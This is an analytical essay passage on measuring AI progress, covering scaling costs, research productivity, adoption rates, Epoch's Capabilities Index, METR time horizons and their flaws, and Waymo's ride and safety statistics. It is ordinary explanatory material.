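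Rising costs might not stop progress. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reader interprets OpenAI as arguing that the value of AI is also growing exponentially, so customers can pay for the extra computing. This computing loop works only while revenue keeps up with costs.

The slowdown hadn't clearly appeared by spring 2026, when Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in line with the faster trend that Epoch AI's index had followed since early 2024. Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought this was most likely due to chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large.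 The faster progress that METR later found at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with a return to the old pace, at least at that company.

If Mythos came from a large increase in training compute, one temporary boost followed another, like Kurzweil's successive S-curves. Progress will return to a seven-month doubling time only if reinforcement learning can no longer be scaled up cheaply and nothing replaces it. Ord's calculations support the claim that cheap scaling will end, but they don't rule out a replacement. The slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

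### When ideas get harder to find

The idea that research gets harder predates reasoning models. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide economic growth into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less to it. The best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each one is less than an eighteenth as productive. The paper reports similar declines across a range of industries, products and firms. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary of an earlier version,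 also mentions medicine and crop yields.

As Clancy explains in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, the economists calculated the number of these "effective researchers" by dividing spending on semiconductor research by researchers' wages. The number therefore goes up when a company buys a more expensive machine for its laboratory, even if it hires nobody.

Moore's law is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the line doesn't show that the effort behind it rose 18-fold. A straight line for AI could likewise depend on rapidly growing budgets. Progress would then slow once budgets stopped growing fast enough, and the chart would not show the slowdown until it had begun.

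Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on a draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, disputes the word "harder". Chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so they were more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling would add more than 30 million times as many transistors as a doubling did in 1970, with only 25 times the researchers. As with the invented series of task lengths, the answer depends on the scale, since research had become vastly more productive when measured in transistors but less productive when measured in doublings.

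The figures also give an estimate of s in the growth equation, dA/dt = c·A^s, where A is chip density. If the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold over 25 doublings of density, it rose by about 12% per doubling. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last, which gives an s of about 0.83.

If AI did the research and became better at it as chips improved, its research capacity would have to rise by only about 12% with each doubling of chip density to keep the pace steady. A bigger rise would accelerate progress, and if capacity doubled each time, s would be about 1.83. So progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Because the number of human researchers can't grow indefinitely, Bloom and colleagues' finding is more worrying for an economy that relies on people than for one in which AI does the research.

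Software may be a tougher case than chips. Epoch AI's estimates of r, the return on research input, imply that each doubling of output needs between 22% and 138% more research capacity. Whether AI can supply that much depends partly on how much researchers gain from faster thinking when they also need chips for experiments. Moore's law shows that ideas can get much harder to find, but we can't infer from it how quickly that will happen in AI or how much of the extra work AI will be able to do.

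### The pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan describes four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor that writes programs. Early adopters try the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions adapt to the technology, which may mean reorganising a business or changing the law.

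Each stage of bringing a technology into use has its own speed limit, so faster invention shortens only part of the process. Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after owners had rearranged buildings and work around them. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the heavy cost of failing to modernise it. Regulation and coordination between organisations cause delays that better software alone can't remove.

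In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they expect slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because impacts will take time even if capabilities advance rapidly. They were therefore unimpressed when people adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. The relevant evidence is what people do with the models, so their argument isn't supported by a weak release or refuted by a breakthrough.

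Deployment gives people access to a technology, while diffusion means they put it to productive use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

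Some barriers disappear quickly, however. When OpenAI made GPT-5 choose automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning, the use of reasoning jumped without users having to learn anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies now have to work on products as well as models, but it also shows that low use can be due to an awkward menu as much as to society's slowness to change.

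More recent surveys show adoption rising steadily. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census Bureau question, or half a percentage point a month. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, reports faster growth among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

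Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would lead us to expect this gap between use and profit. They say that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay, because earlier technology had already made those parts efficient. In law and scientific research, competition can also absorb the gains. If lawyers on both sides can produce more documents in a day, each may have more to answer. Still, companies that already benefited may be benefiting more, even though the share of companies reporting an effect is unchanged.

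Revenue at the leading AI companies, however, has accelerated even on a logarithmic scale. According to Todd, their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue growth can accelerate while the share of firms using AI rises slowly if existing customers use far more of it. Todd warns that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

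Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too little attention to AI that improves itself. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, makes several of the same points with newer evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome external limits by redesigning itself. They wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near self-improving AI, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

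The research loop can run inside one company, so it could speed up while most of the economy changes slowly. By the time AI's effects became obvious, its capability might be far ahead of everyday use. People would then have judged the barriers that held those effects back by how well they worked against much weaker systems.

Slow adoption could also hold back capability itself by weakening the computing and data loops. The revenue figures suggest that this hadn't become a serious constraint by spring 2026. It could become one if training costs keep rising and businesses that have bought AI still can't profit from it.

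## What capability indices and time horizons show

The evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes mostly from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is based on task length. Both rose faster once reasoning models arrived. Public models have since kept roughly to the faster pace, and neither measure shows a clear second speed-up.

### How the Capabilities Index works

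To put different benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who had answered different questions. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, with one formula:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the model's expected score, θ is its ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

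Suppose an easy benchmark has b = 0 and a hard one has b = 3, both with a = 1. Three hypothetical models come out a year apart.

| Model | Ability θ | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Second | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Third | 4 | 98% | 73% |

Ability rises by 2 each year, but the gain shrinks from 38 points to 10 on the easy benchmark and grows from 22 points to 46 on the hard one. Someone who had only one of these benchmarks would mistake steady progress for a slowdown or an acceleration. If the formula is right, the index corrects both mistakes.

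Epoch AI uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the scores. Old and new benchmarks share a scale because some models were tested on both. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

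### The index since 2023

Epoch AI's published scores for four leading models give the outline of the series.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score at each date rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025.

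The scores in the table are close to a steady trend of 15 points a year. A line with that slope through GPT-5's score gives 140 for December 2024, two points below o1, and 166 for September 2026, one point below Astra. Progress seems to speed up again in 2025, from about 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 to about 16 between GPT-5 and Astra. This is because o1 was ahead of the trend when it came out, which makes the following months look slow.

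Other estimates also show only a small second speed-up, if any, among public models. According to the article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of the index shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Over 14 months, that difference adds up to less than 3 points. For comparison, o1 alone was about 2 points above the trend.

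Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that, judging only by public models, one can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. He doubts this because models inside the laboratories are further ahead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that METR found faster progress at Anthropic using an internal version of the index, but that version covers only one company.

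### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took while checking the task.

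Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped formula as the ECI's, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, but METR bases it on how long the task takes people.

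The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80%, and it can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values put β at about 0.41, which gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task. The model's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, and nearly all of the improvement was in longer tasks that it still often failed.

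A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. It is often misread as the time a model can work alone, but AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success rates also differ between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

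### How the chart changed in 2026

In January 2026, METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. METR revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
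| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 became about a fifth shorter, although the models themselves hadn't changed. With the new tasks, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and the old and new trends also used slightly different sets of models. The doubling time for the full series stayed the same because METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models.

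Both versions have a shorter doubling time for recent models than for the whole series, so the evidence for a speed-up didn't depend on the new tasks, although it did become stronger. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's 2025 suggestion that horizons might be doubling every three to five months was based on only six data points.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of three months, a 20% reduction equals about one month of progress, so the mistake had little effect on the overall trend.

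A bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

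METR extended the range of its tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present its tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon on the new tasks is about one working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. If the old and new tasks were comparable, the rise from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 would be three and a half doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

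METR's original chart showed a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and its January version showed about three months for models since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months is between the two, which fits a pace that rose around 2024 and then held steady. Press accounts instead compared it with a doubling time of four months on the "original" chart, which makes progress look slightly faster than before.

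The update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that grades rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. METR has too few judgement tasks, and the grades are too coarse, to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for programming.

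### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Noise can make a straight trend look as if it bends. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a real bend in four measures by fitting eight curves to each. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. In the table, y is the measure, t is the time in years and the other letters are constants.

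| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Line with a possible break | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
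| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Because the second measure is already a logarithm, the last five curves describe time horizons that grow faster than exponentially.

A curve with more constants can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. The main criterion, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

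Frequent releases can also look like rapid progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test with daily values that rose smoothly from one record-setting model to the next, and again with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also checked whether dropping a single observation or a short stretch of the data would change the winner. The overall conclusions did not change.

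Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

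WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which may explain why progress on the benchmark didn't speed up. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

The test gives good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether it sped up once or is still accelerating, because several of the curves with a continually rising rate predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. Six months is too short to separate them. If the pace changed once and the ECI rises at a constant 15 points a year, it gains 7.5 points in six months. If progress is still accelerating and the rate climbs steadily from 15 to 18 over the year, it gains 7.9, which is less than half a point more.

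The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from other models after reasoning models were known to have done well. The index changes slope around April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. A few noisy points could easily shift the estimated date by that much, but an earlier improvement in training could also have started the change.

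METR's own test, in its first paper, gave a different result. It compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic growth for models from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential curve fitted much better than the other two. Most of those models predate the change of pace, so this fit doesn't rule out a steeper exponential at the end of the period. METR also reported in January 2026 that the full series had become slightly less straight on a logarithmic scale.

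### The missing natural unit

The argument that general capability has no natural scale applies to the ECI. If we write φ for e^θ and β for e^b, the formula P = σ(a(θ − b)) becomes P = φ^a/(φ^a + β^a). Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, but when θ rises by the same amount each year, φ grows exponentially. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether 15 points a year is steady or exponential progress, because that depends on whether we call θ or φ ability.

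The change of slope also depends on the choice of scale. Rescaling can turn any rising series into a straight line, including one that bends in April 2024. For instance, if we counted points above 130 as worth about half as much as points below it, the speed-up would disappear, at least from the index.

We can tell a distorted scale from a real change of pace because a distortion would appear at a particular score, whenever a model reached it, while a real change would appear at a particular time or with a particular method. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved faster than other models on the same scale. Where the two groups' scores overlap, stretching or shrinking the scale can't explain the difference. It also can't explain why progress sped up on the maths index but not on WeirdML V2, since Epoch AI built both with versions of the same formula.

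METR's measure avoids part of this problem because it uses hours, a unit people understand. But Marcus and Davis's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) objects to using human working time as a measure of difficulty at all, though it praises the care that went into the tasks. One of the tasks was a payment-processing program that took experts nearly 24 hours on average. A job can take that long because each step is hard or because it has many easy steps, and those two kinds of job may differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

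METR answers part of the objection by excluding work that people could split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each take one. A long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where fixing one fault reveals the next. This makes length a better guide to difficulty, though it doesn't show that going from 20 to 40 hours is as big a step as going from 1 to 2.

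In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure with a more natural unit, which Zvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. After pre-training, a model reads text it hasn't seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

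Loss has a clear unit, but it covers only pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so by this measure the company made almost no progress while the ECI rose by more than 20 points. Losses also aren't directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. And loss hasn't given us a unit for what a model can do, since, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

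### Few long tasks and uncertain timings

Time horizon estimates for the best models are very imprecise. Lee notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. This made many people think progress was speeding up again, but Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein gave the same warning: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

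An imprecise measurement of one model has little effect on a trend that covers many models over several years. A systematic error in the human times is a bigger concern, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version, and the rest of the times were estimates. According to Faisal, the November version also relies mostly on estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. Allowing for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

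The doubling time is so stable because it depends on ratios. If METR overestimates the length of every task by half, every horizon is too long by half, but each model's horizon is still the same multiple of the previous model's. An error that grows with task length is more damaging. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks, but the tasks it lists at 40 hours take only 20. When the horizon rises from the first kind of task to the second, it appears to double 5.3 times but has doubled only 4.3 times, so METR would overstate the rate of progress by about 23%.

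ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and cause the chart to understate progress. Poor estimates for the longest tasks could push the result in either direction. But the error would have to be much larger for the true pace to be half the measured one. A measured gain of 5.3 doublings would have to be only 2.7 in reality, so tasks listed at 40 hours would really take about six and a half hours.

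In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects to the people METR timed, calling them a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. METR says that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also lacked the background knowledge people have in their own jobs, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. The choice of people matters more for interpreting the horizon's level than its growth rate, as long as the same kind of person is timed on short and long tasks.

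### Tasks that a computer can mark

Witkin's main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR had already listed most of the reasons itself. A computer marks every answer, which rules out most work that requires judging what a good result would be. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to save a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole task. Real jobs often have all of these difficulties.

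In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of current AI. When people said that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, he replied that the existing tasks would still have left plenty of room to measure progress at a success rate of 80% or 95%. His example of a two-hour job outside programming is watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. He suspects that much of the recent gain came from the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. Those gains would still count as progress in AI systems, but they might not carry over to work where no tool can check the answer.

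METR agrees with much of this. The systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. But it defends the trend by pointing out that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates, and that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels.

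*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives reasons to think the tests could understate what models can do. AI agents have written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Either would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons would suggest. Both jobs were very precisely specified, so they strengthen the case for rapid progress on the kind of work METR tests but provide little evidence about other kinds.

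### Could both yardsticks share one artefact?

The ECI and the time horizon agree closely. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15 points a year. These rates are close to METR's figures before and after the change of pace. Some agreement is inevitable, since the rule comes from models that have scores on both measures.

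The capability index and the time horizon agree, but they could be wrong in the same way. Both use mostly tasks that software can check, and companies began training heavily on such tasks when reasoning models arrived. Both measures would therefore have risen faster even if ability at other work had kept improving at its old pace. The maths index in Epoch AI's test has the same weakness, so it isn't independent evidence. WeirdML V2 is the closest to an outside check, and it showed no speed-up.

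According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned in its study of Anthropic that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration on every measure.

Copying the test answers is a less likely explanation for METR's results. Marcus and Davis noted that METR had kept most of its tasks unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. A company can still train on similar tasks, but a model that learns to do them has gained a real skill, even if a narrow one.

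Measurements of everyday work offer a better check on progress than another benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks that its employees give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress therefore extended to real work, at least at a company that builds AI. These success rates are far lower than those on METR's chart, where models were already completing tasks of just over four hours half the time in late 2025.

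Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because an expert on a familiar project needs less time than a newcomer, but Naam says the expected difference was at most tenfold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also argues that the two horizons are rising at different rates, which would make the gap matter more, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

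We can check this roughly with OpenAI's figures by treating the two groups of tasks as 3 hours and 6 hours long and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% figures require a long extrapolation from two points, but the one for October is close to Naam's.

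On this evidence, models quickly got better at long research tasks but barely more reliable on short ones, much as Opus 4.5 did on METR's tasks. The 50% horizon grew at a pace not much slower than METR's, while the 80% horizon grew very little. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now give the agents harder work of the same length, the success rates understate how much the models have improved.

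## How fast systems that sense and act in the world improve

The speed-up in AI since 2024 appears mainly in code, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Cars, robots and weather services also depend on sensors, networks and machinery. Public records are good enough to compare cars and weather forecasts from year to year. Waymo's service has spread quickly, but its cars' safety has improved only slightly. Weather forecasts made an unusually large advance around 2025, due to both better physics and AI.

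### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks in other fields. METR used published scores rather than running new experiments, and estimated how long the tasks would take a person, in one case by having a staff member time himself on sample maths problems. Many benchmarks had only an overall public score, which isn't enough to work out both a model's time horizon and how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For these, METR assumed that success falls at the same rate as on its own software tasks, then found the horizon that would reproduce the score. It warns that this estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

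| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition maths | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | – | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but growth rates differ widely between fields. Over two years, a doubling time of four months gives a 64-fold increase, while one of 20 months gives a 2.3-fold increase.

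Models were poor at using computers but improved at a normal rate, which put their computer use about two years behind their software work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, more than 75% of the failures that its creators sampled involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. But inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the poor performance, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page directly.

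The method failed for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video needn't be harder than one about a short video. METR left video out of its main comparison.

Driving improved most slowly, and its data came from a different kind of source. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software requires a driver who is ready to take over, and volunteers record how far the car travels between these takeovers, called disengagements. METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate and average k minutes apart, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is 50% when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so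 a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

The 20-month figure may not be the natural pace of physical systems. Drivers may switch the software on only where they trust it. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, in which case the trend doesn't describe the best driving systems. Driving was also the only field for which METR used records of real use rather than benchmarks. Developers can train models on tasks like those in benchmarks, and people may tend to write benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. So driving could appear to improve more slowly than coding because it involves machinery and traffic, or because it was measured in real use. OpenAI's coding agents, which involve no machinery, also became reliable on real tasks much more slowly than one would expect from METR's chart.

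### Driverless cars

Waymo doesn't publish the record that METR needed, but figures are available for its rides, mileage and crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports 50,000 weekly rides for May 2024 and 500,000 for March 2026.

| Period | Weekly rides at the end | Increase | Doubling time |
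|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 5 months |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 11 months |

Waymo added more rides in the last period than in any earlier one, but the time it took for rides to double had more than doubled. eWeek had suggested that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 if it kept up its earlier pace, but it reached half that number.

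Growth in Waymo's California rides then became uneven. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that rides there fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. Rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, but that was only 8% above April's peak.

Mileage has also grown more slowly in Waymo's older markets. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 (CleanTechnica, 2025, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*) and 170.7 million up to December (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*). These figures and Waymo's later totals imply that its cars drove about 43 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the last quarter of 2025, then 45 million and 47 million in the next two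 quarters. The fast growth in 2026 was in newer cities, most of which these totals leave out.

Rides and miles measure how much people use the cars. To judge how well they drive, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. An early peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The figures in the first row below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), and the later crash figures from Waymo.

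| Data up to | Total driverless miles | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Nearly 100 million | 91% | 80% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% |

The apparent steady improvement in the column for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Waymo calculated that by June 2026 its cars had been in 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes for Waymo, against about 58 for human drivers. The March figures also imply about three, against 50 for human drivers. The percentage therefore rose because Waymo drove for another quarter without adding a serious crash. At its earlier rate, it would have expected only about 0.7 serious crashes in that distance, so a quarter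 without one is little evidence of improvement. Three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

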